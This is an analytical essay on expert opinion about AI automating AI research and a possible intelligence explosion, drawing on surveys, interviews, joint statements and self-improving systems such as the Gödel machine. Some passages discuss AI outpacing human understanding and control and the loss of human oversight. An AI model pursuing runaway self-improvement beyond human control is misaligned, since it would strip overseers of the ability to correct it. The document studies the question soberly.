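In the first two rows, 29 percent of the 232 respondents (about 67 people) leaned towards the argument. In the last two, 50 percent (about 116 people) leaned against it. Even in a perfectly random sample of this size, chance could move the 29 percent by about six percentage points in either direction, which is much too little to close the gap.

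The 2023 paper charts these answers and states in the caption that a majority since 2016 had chosen "quite likely", "likely" or an "about even chance". For 2016, those answers add up to 50 percent (12 + 17 + 21), which is at best a bare majority and depends on including the 21 percent who chose "about even". Counting that 21 percent with the less favourable answers instead gives 71 percent (21 + 24 + 26) who thought the argument had no better than about an even chance. Both sums are correct, but people who answered "about even" did not take a side and should not be counted as supporters or opponents.

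The median also needs care. Grace and colleagues report it as "41–60%", which suggests an evenly divided field, though the median respondent was at the bottom of that range. Half of the 2016 respondents, to the nearest percent, were below the range, so a handful of different answers would have changed the reported median to "unlikely".

When AI Impacts asked about a dramatic speed-up of technology after high-level machine intelligence, the median answer was a 20 percent chance within two years and an 80 percent chance within thirty. So the half of respondents who called the explosion argument unlikely may still expect some acceleration, and some of them may have objected mainly to the argument's five-year limit. A researcher who expects technology to speed up tenfold over two decades disagrees with Good about how sudden the change would be, but still expects an enormous one.

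Respondents' median probability for superintelligence, meaning machines vastly better than people at all professions, was 10 percent after two years and 50 percent after thirty. Both figures are lower than those for a dramatic speed-up. Perhaps many thought that large numbers of human-level machines, working cheaply and without rest, would be enough to transform technology.

### Earlier dates, the same view of acceleration

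ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. If researchers had also become more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion, their answers about it should have changed too.

The median answers hardly changed across the three survey rounds. The median for the intelligence explosion argument was "41–60%" each time, and the medians for a dramatic speed-up stayed at 20 and 80 percent. Only the median for vastly superior machines after thirty years changed, rising from 50 percent in 2016 to 60 percent in 2022 and staying there. Grace and colleagues concluded that the median participant "did not overall expect an intelligence explosion" but gave it a substantial probability.

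So up to 2023, researchers changed their minds far more about when capable machines would arrive than about what those machines would lead to. This fits Selman's account of colleagues who had grown more optimistic about human-level AI, but it is not evidence that they had come to agree about acceleration.

The evidence for stability has a weakness, because opinion can shift within a range 20 points wide. The 2016 median was at the bottom of the range, so opinion could have risen by more than 15 points without changing the reported answer. The two probability questions are a better check because respondents could give any figure, and three of the four medians did not change. However, each 2023 median came from only about 300 people, because AI Impacts puts most of its questions to randomly chosen groups of respondents to keep the survey short.

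AI Impacts also asked researchers whether their own area had progressed faster in the first or the second half of their time in it. In 2023, 60 percent said the second half and 17 percent the first, and the answers in 2016 and 2022 leaned the same way. But respondents had worked in their area for a median of only five years, and more money and more researchers could explain the faster progress without any contribution from AI.

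The team also asked how progress over the previous decade would have changed if the field had had only half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought that a slower fall in the cost of computing would have hurt progress most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have hurt it least. These answers fit poorly with the expectation that automated researchers will cause an explosion, since AI systems that do research add mostly to those last two inputs. But the differences between the inputs were modest, and so many people answered 0 or 100 percent that the team suspected some had misread the question.

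Portfolio reports the 2024 round's results on timelines and risks but does not mention the questions about an intelligence explosion. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved another five years earlier, to 2042. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance, up from 5 percent a year earlier, that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

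### Polls outside the series

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled experts in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of an even chance of high-level machine intelligence between about 2040 and 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075. Respondents expected superintelligence to follow in less than thirty years, though few expected it at once. AI Impacts later found similar views, with a 50 or 60 percent chance of vastly superior machines within thirty years of human-level ones, but only a 10 percent chance within two.

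The most recent large panel is that of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed them about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

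A typical expert who gives an 80 percent chance of arrival before 2100, and puts half of that probability before 2050, believes there is a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent chance of arrival by 2050. Without the condition that arrival happens before 2100, her date for an even chance must be later than 2050. This panel was more cautious than AI Impacts' 2024 respondents, who gave 2042. That is surprising because the institute left out physical work, while AI Impacts included every task.

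Nobody can yet say exactly how to recognise some of these outcomes, so the institute asks the panel's experts to predict what the panel itself will conclude. Their answers are easy to misread. The institute had reported one result as a 23 percent probability of a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. After a critic objected in an online forum discussion of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute reworded it as the average expert's prediction that 23 percent of panel members would say this scenario matched events best. The two differ because a forecaster could be certain that the rapid scenario will not happen and still expect 23 percent of her colleagues to say that it has.

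In the first days of October 2026, the online publication Cybernews asked people who had published or contributed to AI papers directly about recursive self-improvement. It described a system that helps create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports the answers from 103 of them.

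Of those 103 people, 26.2 percent thought that AI systems could already do this, and another 21.4 percent expected it within two years. Another 35 percent expected it to take between three and 25 years, and 2.9 percent (three people) said it would never happen. These answers are nearly two years newer than those in AI Impacts' latest survey, and they show that researchers disagree widely about whether the process has begun. But with so few respondents, the 26.2 percent could be off by eight or nine points even if recruitment had been random, and respondents to an online media poll are unlikely to be a random sample. Self-improvement of this kind could also continue without accelerating, so saying that AI can already do it is not the same as predicting an intelligence explosion.

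### The five claims in the survey answers

*Possibility* receives the widest support. High-level machine intelligence covers every task, including AI research, and in every round of AI Impacts' survey the average forecast gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving well within this century. In the Cybernews poll, only 3.9 percent said that artificial general intelligence could not be built. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a 50 percent chance that a machine could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years, and that one could replicate such a paper within 12. "AI researcher" was the only one of four occupations whose forecast date for full automation was earlier in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. Respondents skipped the question about how many years it would take to automate AI researchers more often than any other ordinary question in the 2023 survey, though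 nine in ten answered it.

AI Impacts' questions about high-level machine intelligence do not cover the *means* claim, that today's methods or close successors will be enough. A respondent who answers 2042 may be thinking of larger language models or of an invention nobody has yet made. In the Cybernews poll, which covered methods, 52.4 percent thought general intelligence would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 percent thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2 percent thought they might be. Both this poll and the AAAI survey on scaling up current methods concerned general intelligence, which is a more demanding goal than machines that surpass people at AI research alone.

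The AI Impacts questions come closest to measuring views on *acceleration*, but each one is conditional. Respondents had to suppose that AI already does nearly all research, or that machines already outperform people at everything, and then judge what would follow. They did not say how likely they thought the whole sequence was. A respondent could think the explosion argument is "quite likely" to be correct and also think that the conditions for it will not exist for a century.

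AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of when machines will be capable, not when progress will start to compound. AI that speeds up AI research could arrive decades before machines that can do every task, since it doesn't need to be able to install a kitchen or comfort a patient. A forecast of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence is therefore compatible with an acceleration that began in 2026. The Cybernews question about self-improvement is more relevant, but its respondents did not say whether they expected the gains to compound.

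None of these surveys measured support for the *consequence* claim, that events would escape human prediction and control. The nearest evidence is from 2023, when AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely it was that a failure to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10 percent. On another question, 68 percent thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to have good long-run outcomes than bad ones. A singularity in Kurzweil's sense would be both unpredictable and very good, so these results don't distinguish people who expect one from other optimists.

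*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that the forecasting panel's median expert expected AI to be comparable by 2040 to a "technology of the century". That would be a large effect, but one with historical precedent. Electricity might fit the description, and people could still understand their own affairs after it arrived.

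Nobody has asked the same researchers about all five claims, so it is unknown how many accept all of them. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked each participant only one of the three questions about an intelligence explosion, so the answers don't show whether the people who accepted the argument also expected vastly superior machines.

### Who answers

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys point out that most of the people invited do not reply. With a response rate of 15 percent, the views of those who don't reply could overturn any result. If 40 percent of respondents accept a claim but only 20 percent of nonrespondents would, the true share is 0.15 × 40 + 0.85 × 20 = 23 percent, much closer to the nonrespondents' figure.

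In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Grace compared the response rate with an analysis of 199 surveys. The median rate in that analysis was 26 percent, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10 percent. Another recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4 percent. By these comparisons, AI Impacts did about as well as anyone could expect, but the 85 percent who didn't respond may have different views from those who did.

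Grace's better arguments concern why people reply. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so few recipients could have known the survey would mention extinction. AI Impacts paid respondents, which attracts people with no strong feelings about the subject. About 95 percent of those who answered one question reached the end, so hardly anyone can have quit because they objected to the questions. She accepted that researchers who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, but only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

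She also looked separately at people who had thought about those effects "a little" or "very little". Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for everyone. This is strong evidence that committed worriers did not produce the result on extinction. It's less useful for the questions about an intelligence explosion, because that topic may interest both worriers and enthusiasts, and so few people answered each question that a subgroup would be very small.

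AI Impacts compared some characteristics of those who replied and those who did not. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia were also less likely to reply, and those who replied expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than other respondents did. If they had replied at the same rate as everyone else, the survey would have given somewhat earlier dates.

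The choice of conferences could also bias the results, because even a perfect response rate would not include people who were never invited. Researchers from the six venues used in 2023 gave much the same opinions as those from the original two, which suggests that the choice among academic conferences matters little. But staff at the frontier laboratories publish less at such venues than they once did, and Portfolio reports that the team thinks they are probably under-represented. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that experts in general may be biased towards optimism, because people who doubt a field's potential are less likely to join it.

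### How the question is put

The largest difference within AI Impacts' own results comes from how the question is worded. Respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047, but the date they gave for the same chance of machines doing all occupations was 2116. An occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap was still 56 years in 2024.

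Grace and colleagues do not know the reason. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time, then name a job likely to be among the last automated, which may have reminded them of the difficulties of automation. Some may also have thought about adoption, despite the instruction not to. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combined the two versions and found a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. This range represents the answers more accurately than either headline year.

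The form of the question also affects the forecast. The team asked half of the respondents for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would become 50 percent likely, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years. It asked the other half for the probability at fixed dates, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. AI Impacts reports the average of the two forms because it doesn't know which is more accurate. Its questions about a dramatic speed-up used only fixed intervals of two and thirty years. If the same effect applies there, asking researchers how long the change would take might have led them to predict a faster one.

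AI Impacts' main defence is that it tests for these effects and publishes the results, whereas most pollsters ask a question in only one way and never learn whether the effects are present. This openness is a good reason to trust its honesty, but the effects mean that any single year's results deserve little weight. Comparisons between rounds are more reliable because the wording stayed the same. Respondents in 2023 forecast earlier dates than those in 2022 for both tasks and occupations, and even the answer form that produced later dates in 2023 gave a shorter wait than the combined 2022 forecast.

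### Whether AI researchers can forecast

Knowing how to train a neural network is a different skill from predicting what the field will do in twenty years. Grace and colleagues concede this and note that subject experts have often forecast badly. Their own results also give reason for caution. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence became 13 years earlier, but the dates for 32 specific tasks became only one year earlier on average. The respondents may have revised their general impression of AI much more than their expectations of particular abilities.

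Experts also disagree too much for most of them to be right. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous math problems, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts gave 81 percent and another quarter gave 30 percent.

Grace replies that policy already depends on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the decision-maker's own. She thinks the forecasts refute the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried, though she doesn't claim that they are reliable. To refute that belief, a survey only has to record what researchers think. The same reasoning applies to whether researchers agree about the singularity, since even a mistaken forecast is evidence of what the forecaster believes.

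AI experts' recent forecasts have held up better than critics might have expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of general AI by 2030. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

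If the experts of 2024 made the same mistake over longer periods, their dates for high-level machine intelligence are too late. Their answers about an intelligence explosion are harder to correct in this way. Todd could compare predictions about AI capabilities with the systems companies later built, but no one has yet observed what happens after machines can do every task, so there are no results to check either the 29 percent or the 50 percent against.

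## What researchers say in interviews and joint statements

Surveys show how many researchers hold a view but seldom why. Interviewers can ask for reasons, but they reach far fewer people. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report on 25 interviews about AI systems that do AI research and the intelligence explosion that might follow. Nearly all the participants accepted that recursive self-improvement is possible, but most also gave reasons why it might not lead to an explosion.

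### Twenty-five interviews

The team invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in August or September 2025. Seven worked at frontier laboratories, which the team defined as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

The interviewer defined each key term when it first came up. An intelligence explosion meant AI that develops more advanced AI, which then does the same "faster and better than the last time", until the process no longer needs people. The published paper contains two versions of this definition. One describes the result as exponential growth in AI capabilities, and the other as explosive growth "beyond our comprehension", which includes part of the consequence claim. A participant who expected steep progress that people could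 still follow might accept only the first version.

The team defined automated AI research loosely to avoid leading participants. The definition covered any AI system able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. A good coding assistant might already qualify, so two participants who both called automated research an urgent risk may have had very different systems in mind.

Field identified the recurring themes in the transcripts by himself, so nobody knows how often another reader would have disagreed with him. For the charts of participants' positions, the team had Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, classify the transcripts one at a time and allowed it to answer "unsure".

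*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) later reported how many participants expected current scaling trends to be enough. The table combines this count with the main counts from the earlier paper.

| What participants said | Number |
|---|---|
| Automated AI research is one of the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 of 25 |
| AI will develop gradually from a coding assistant into an autonomous researcher | 17 of 25 |
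| Technical limits give some reason to doubt explosive growth | 16 of 25 |
| Scaling trends will continue until AI can match human AI researchers | 12 of the 21 who clearly addressed it |
| AI could not achieve recursive self-improvement | 2 of 25 |

At least 11 people must have both called automated research one of the gravest AI risks and voiced doubts about explosive growth, since 20 + 16 − 25 = 11. The two positions are compatible. In 18 interviews, participants feared that automated research would amplify all the other risks of AI, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Neither fear requires a runaway process. If AI research went just three times as fast, a dangerous capability that was six years away would arrive in two, and regulators would have four fewer years to prepare.

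Field and colleagues also used a much looser standard for the 16 doubters than for the two who dismissed the idea. To count as dismissing it, a participant had to clearly reject the whole premise, whereas one sceptical passage in an hour's conversation could put a transcript among the 16. The interviewer invited such passages by asking participants whether they were "skeptical of parts" of the idea.

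Field and colleagues are not consistent about what the 16 doubted. In one passage, they say 16 transcripts mention any potential constraint on automated research, and in another, they say 16 express scepticism about explosive growth. In his later essay, Field describes 16 interviewees as sceptical of positive feedback itself, which is a stronger position. Eleven participants named computing power as a limit, but some of them thought engineers could overcome it by scaling up. Five named data. Fifteen thought having good research ideas was a different skill from carrying them out, and many of them expected having ideas to be harder to automate.

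Other counts differ too. In one part of the paper, two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but in another, "all but one" acknowledged that autonomous improvement was possible. Field writes in his essay that his interviewees "do not disagree about whether recursive AI improvement is possible", which leaves no dissenters. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of 25 expected companies or governments to reserve the most capable research systems for internal use. In the results, only ten of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected this of the companies, while four expected public release and six gave mixed answers. Even counting the mixed answers, the total is 16, one fewer than in the abstract.

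These differences don't change the overall result. Agreement was nearly complete on possibility but not on acceleration. But someone who read only the essay could miss that one or two of the 25 rejected even the weakest claim.

### Laboratories and universities

Field and colleagues found the clearest division between laboratory and university researchers. Most laboratory researchers saw a clear path to automating AI research by steadily improving existing methods, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Everyone from a frontier company said recursive self-improvement was regularly discussed at work, whereas academics often said they had thought little about it. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all, and another said that anyone who raised it at a university risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot".

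There were exceptions on both sides. A professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. A laboratory researcher expected a much more gradual change than a machine suddenly starting to improve itself. One student doubted that current language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, but expected AI to find much more efficient ways of training models within a year or two.

Laboratory researchers may know more because they use new models before anyone else. One former laboratory researcher remembered arguments against rapid progress from two and four years earlier that had "just turned out to be false". Todd's comparison of forecasts gives this some support, since he found that AI experts in general had underestimated recent progress. But researchers can't tell from rapid improvement alone whether the next improvements will compound. If access to unreleased models were the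 main reason for the gap, the gap should shrink each time a company releases one, which someone could check by repeating the interviews.

Incentives could also explain the gap. Sceptical participants pointed out that AI companies answer to investors and gain by exaggerating. When Anthropic claimed that its industry might be on the cusp of recursive self-improvement, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported outsiders' doubts. However, Field's participants had little reason to exaggerate, because their identities and employers were concealed. Company researchers' salaries and shares may still affect what they sincerely believe. Academics also have incentives to express doubt. One professor said that academics take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance, and a laboratory researcher thought that academics feared losing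 their funding if they discussed the subject.

Self-selection would produce a gap even if knowledge and money never changed anyone's mind, because people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to leave a university for a laboratory. This explanation is the hardest to doubt, though nobody knows how much of the gap it accounts for. The four former laboratory researchers had seen the inside of a company but no longer drew a salary from one. They had mixed views about the path to automated research, which counts a little against inside knowledge as the whole explanation. But four is a very small sample, and those who leave may have been more sceptical to begin with.

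Some of the disagreement may be geographical. A professor from China said that people there thought an intelligence explosion was far off or impossible, and that Chinese AI companies cared mainly about applications. European participants described similar scepticism. Field and colleagues call this evidence speculative, and their definition of a frontier company excluded every Chinese firm.

### Who was likely to be asked

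Field and colleagues used a non-random sample of 25 participants. They found seven by searching the literature for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops, including one on models that improve themselves without human supervision. The other ten came through participants' recommendations and contacts from ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a Berkeley programme that trains AI safety researchers and funded the study.

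Of the 182 people they invited, 14 percent took part, about the same as the response rate in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. But AI Impacts wrote to authors from every area of machine learning, while Field was unlikely to invite, for example, a medical imaging researcher who had never thought about self-improving AI. If the PhD student was right that most AI researchers do not think about the problem, the study left most of them out.

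Recruiting people through recommendations, known as snowball sampling, can also skew the sample because people tend to recommend others who think as they do. The team tried to counter this by asking for names of people who might disagree and inviting authors who had criticised the idea in print. This probably brought in a wider range of arguments, but it could not make the balance of views representative.

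The sampling affects some findings more than others. Contacts of an AI safety programme are likely to worry about AI, so we may learn little about the wider field from the 20 out of 25 participants who ranked automated research among the most urgent risks. The division between laboratory and university researchers is less affected, since the same team recruited both groups, though it may have found them in different ways. The participants' reasons are the most useful part, because the quality of an argument does not depend on how the sample was chosen. Field and colleagues make no definitive claim about a consensus.

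### Two earlier studies

Two smaller sets of interviews took place in 2024, before AI agents could do much research. In one, reported in *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) funded the work, according to its *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Three interviewees worked at large industrial laboratories or had recently left one. The others came from open-source projects, universities and a start-up.

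Owen asked eight researchers what AI would do to their own work within five years. Two were pessimistic, and one thought a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent was an extremely optimistic upper limit. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from a researcher's plain-language description, which might automate half or more of their current work. All eight thought automation in those five years would mostly affect coding and debugging, rather than choosing hypotheses or analyzing results.

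Owen's eight participants agreed much more about what capable agents would do than about when such agents would exist. Owen showed them a hard debugging task, and six of them said that AI able to handle such work would significantly speed up AI research. AI Impacts' surveys found the same pattern, with respondents' dates decades apart. But Owen's participants were judging a speed-up from better tools, which is a much smaller claim than an intelligence explosion.

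In March 2024, Jared Leibowich and two colleagues presented five current or former employees of leading AI companies with a thought experiment, described in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). Each employee of an AI company gets 30 equally skilled digital copies that think 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much mental labour. Computing power for experiments keeps growing at its usual rate. The five estimated that AI progress would go roughly two to 20 times as fast.

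Most of the five expected computing power to be the main limit, because an experiment takes time to run however quickly someone designs it. Their estimates also imply different patterns of progress. One researcher thought the next three years' worth of progress would take about four months, but ten years' worth would take three or four years. After the initial burst, progress would therefore slow to about twice the normal rate. Another thought three years' worth would take one year and ten years' worth only one or two. Progress would then keep accelerating, with the last seven years' worth taking a year at most.

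Both researchers accepted the premise of full automation but disagreed about whether the gains would grow or fade. The premise meant that nobody had to judge two of the main uncertainties, whether full automation was likely and whether the copies would have enough computing power to run on. Leibowich's team found its participants through professional contacts and thought they best represented researchers who already expected fast progress. Even in that group, one of the five expected the first three years' worth of progress to take two years.

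### What Chan and colleagues put their names to

Unlike an interview, a joint statement requires its signatories to agree on a text. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September 2026, is the most prominent statement of this kind. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI; Andrew Barto, who with Sutton wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Economists, lawyers and policy researchers also signed. They all wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

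The 22 authors assert with little qualification that AI systems now produce most of the code inside the companies that build them, and are on track to automate most of the work of AI research "within a few years". Two of Owen's eight participants had predicted something close to this for 2029, and two had expected only modest help from AI. The 22 authors also assert that society is not sufficiently prepared. They want governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to slow it if necessary, and plan for the consequences.

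They are more careful about the intelligence explosion itself. They write that "preliminary evidence suggests that" automated research could cause one. They call the path to an explosion coherent and consistent with the evidence, and they write that automation "might soon" trigger one, but they give no probability. They think people should take the possibility of full automation within a few years seriously, but they don't forecast it.

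They leave most questions about the mechanism open. They think diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but they rely on estimates of the returns to research effort that use limited data and simplified models. They find the evidence on computing power mixed. They know of no data on which research tasks will resist automation, and no direct evidence on how much slow steps, such as months-long training runs, would delay progress. They think AI's productivity gains have not yet reached the level an explosion requires.

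They also do not claim that an intelligence explosion would certainly transform the world. They say it could lead to loss of human control and the collapse of checks on power, as well as faster medical cures. But they concede that even AI superior to people in general might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

News coverage can blur these distinctions. In the Axios article *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) wrote that, according to the paper, AI models able to improve themselves "will create" an intelligence explosion. Further down, he reported that the authors considered one far from certain. Someone who read only the first statement would think Hinton and Bengio had predicted an explosion, when they had written that one was possible and worth preparing for.

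Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who co-chaired AAAI's sceptical panel of 2009, has now co-signed a call for governments to prepare at the highest level. His two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since he already favoured some advance work in 2009. But the 2026 paper claims that AI will soon automate most AI research, and the panel's summary contains no similar claim. Horvitz has probably changed his mind about the timing of automation, but it is less clear that he now expects an explosion.

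### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two months earlier, on 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It is much shorter than Chan's paper and even more cautious. The signatories write in the opening that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", as quoted in thezvi's blog post supporting the letter, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This describes only what the companies believe might be the case, so an employee who thought they were mistaken could still sign it truthfully.

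The signatories assume that automation will accelerate AI progress, but add that it is hard to predict exactly how much. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes their central warning that there is "a real risk" that capabilities will rapidly accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The warning combines the claims about acceleration and its consequences, but presents them only as a risk.

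Fortune (2026) reports that they wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, because these do not yet exist. They did not ask for a pause. A researcher could support the effort as insurance while doubting that anyone would ever use the tools.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the public list of signatories on the day of publication. It had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories and OpenAI 330, together 76 percent of the list. Google had 191 and Meta 62. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive, and The Decoder reported that safety researchers were well represented. But the list also includes recruiters, sales staff and a content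 producer, so not all the signatories are researchers. The total later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

Many of the signatories needed little courage to sign. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language. Employees of either company who signed were therefore agreeing with their employer. They were not asking it to give up its position either, because the signatories wanted any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. Nearly a quarter of the signatories still remained anonymous, perhaps because they feared repercussions or only wanted privacy.

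### What a signature shows

A signature on a joint statement is good evidence that a person accepts the text, but not that they believe anything stronger. Organisers who want many signatures have a reason to write cautiously, and more cautious wording makes each signature less informative. Field's study suggests that this is a problem in practice. At least 11 of his 25 participants were seriously concerned but had doubts about explosive growth, and any of those 11 could have signed "Pacing the Frontier" without contradicting what they told him.

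The number of signatures gives a minimum level of support but not the proportion of researchers who agree. No one has reported how many people read either text and declined to sign. Researchers who think an intelligence explosion is unlikely had no competing statement to sign, so a comparison of signatures would leave them out.

The statements and studies are also less independent than they look, and their agreement may partly reflect the views of a small group who work together and read each other's work. Pachocki, Clark and Dawn Song (a Berkeley professor and research executive at Meta) signed the letter and co-wrote Chan's paper. Tom Davidson of Forethought worked on that paper and on Leibowich's interviews. Daniel Eth, who also co-wrote the paper, coined the term for automated AI research that Field adapted for his interviews.

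Who signed is more informative than how many did. In 2015, Alexander had to search for the ten researchers on his list. The 2026 signatories include the heads of research at companies that are trying to automate AI research. A company may gain from warnings that make its products sound powerful, but Barto, Hinton and Bengio did not sign as employees of one. Together, the signatories refute the claim that only outsiders and marketing departments take an intelligence explosion seriously, but the statement doesn't show how many of their colleagues expect one.

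## The dispute over which AI methods could improve themselves

If AI researchers now argue only about algorithms, they should disagree mainly about which kinds of system can improve themselves. The candidates include a theoretical machine that rewrites itself only after proving the change will help, programs that evolve by trial and error, and AI agents that run experiments for days. All but the first depend on language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

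Every candidate method needs a way to tell an improvement from a mistake. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call this the evaluator in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, their survey of 1,250 papers. It may be a proof checker, a set of software tests, another AI model or a person. They found that systems with more reliable evaluators had achieved more convincing self-improvement.

| Approach | What changes | Test of a change | What people supply |
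|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Any part of its own code | A proof that the change pays | Axioms about the hardware, the environment and the goal |
| AlphaEvolve | A program that solves a stated problem | A score | The problem, a first program and the scoring rule |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code around a fixed language model | A coding benchmark | The model, the benchmark and the search procedure |
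| Training on checked answers | The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts | An answer key, software test or proof checker | The checker and usually the problems |
| Research agents | Experiments, papers or another model's training | Expert reviewers or a benchmark | The research question and the budget |

### A machine that must prove its improvements

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who helped organise the 2026 workshop in Rio, gave an exact account of a self-improving machine in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The machine is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel.

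The machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world by some ordinary method, and may do it badly. The other searches for proofs. The programmer also supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the starting software, the environment as far as she knows it, and the machine's goal. A typical goal is the total reward, u, that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

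u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here t is the present moment, T is the end of the machine's life, r is the reward at each moment, and E is the expected value given the present state of the machine and its surroundings. The proof searcher goes through possible rewrites and tries to prove that making one immediately would give a higher u than leaving the software alone. Once it succeeds, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher itself.

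If the machine leaves its software alone, it can still find a better rewrite later. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 10 to 12, but continuing to search would raise it to 13. The machine cannot prove that rewriting now is better, because it isn't, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber could therefore show that any rewrite the machine makes is the best available one, given its axioms and resources.

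Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore some improvements because it cannot prove that they help, and a machine with limited time must also ignore those whose proofs take too long to find. The practical difficulty is worse. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to an AI programmer. The tool might help, or it might confuse a model trained for a different set-up, and they consider it impossible in practice to prove which will happen. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that no one could build a workable version of the Gödel machine until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the best-known systems since then have replaced proof with experiment.

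The Gödel machine therefore has no experimental record to compare with those of the other approaches, but Google DeepMind has used proof successfully on a narrower problem. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) reports that teams of agents based on its Gemini 4 model looked for more efficient quantum algorithms. No existing computer can test the resulting circuits, so DeepMind required a proof of every result. The agents wrote the proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step, and could add an idea to their shared notebook only after it had passed. They reduced the resources needed for one circuit, used in nuclear fusion research, by a factor of 11.8. The figures come from the company, and its researchers attributed part of the success to their own knowledge of quantum algorithms.

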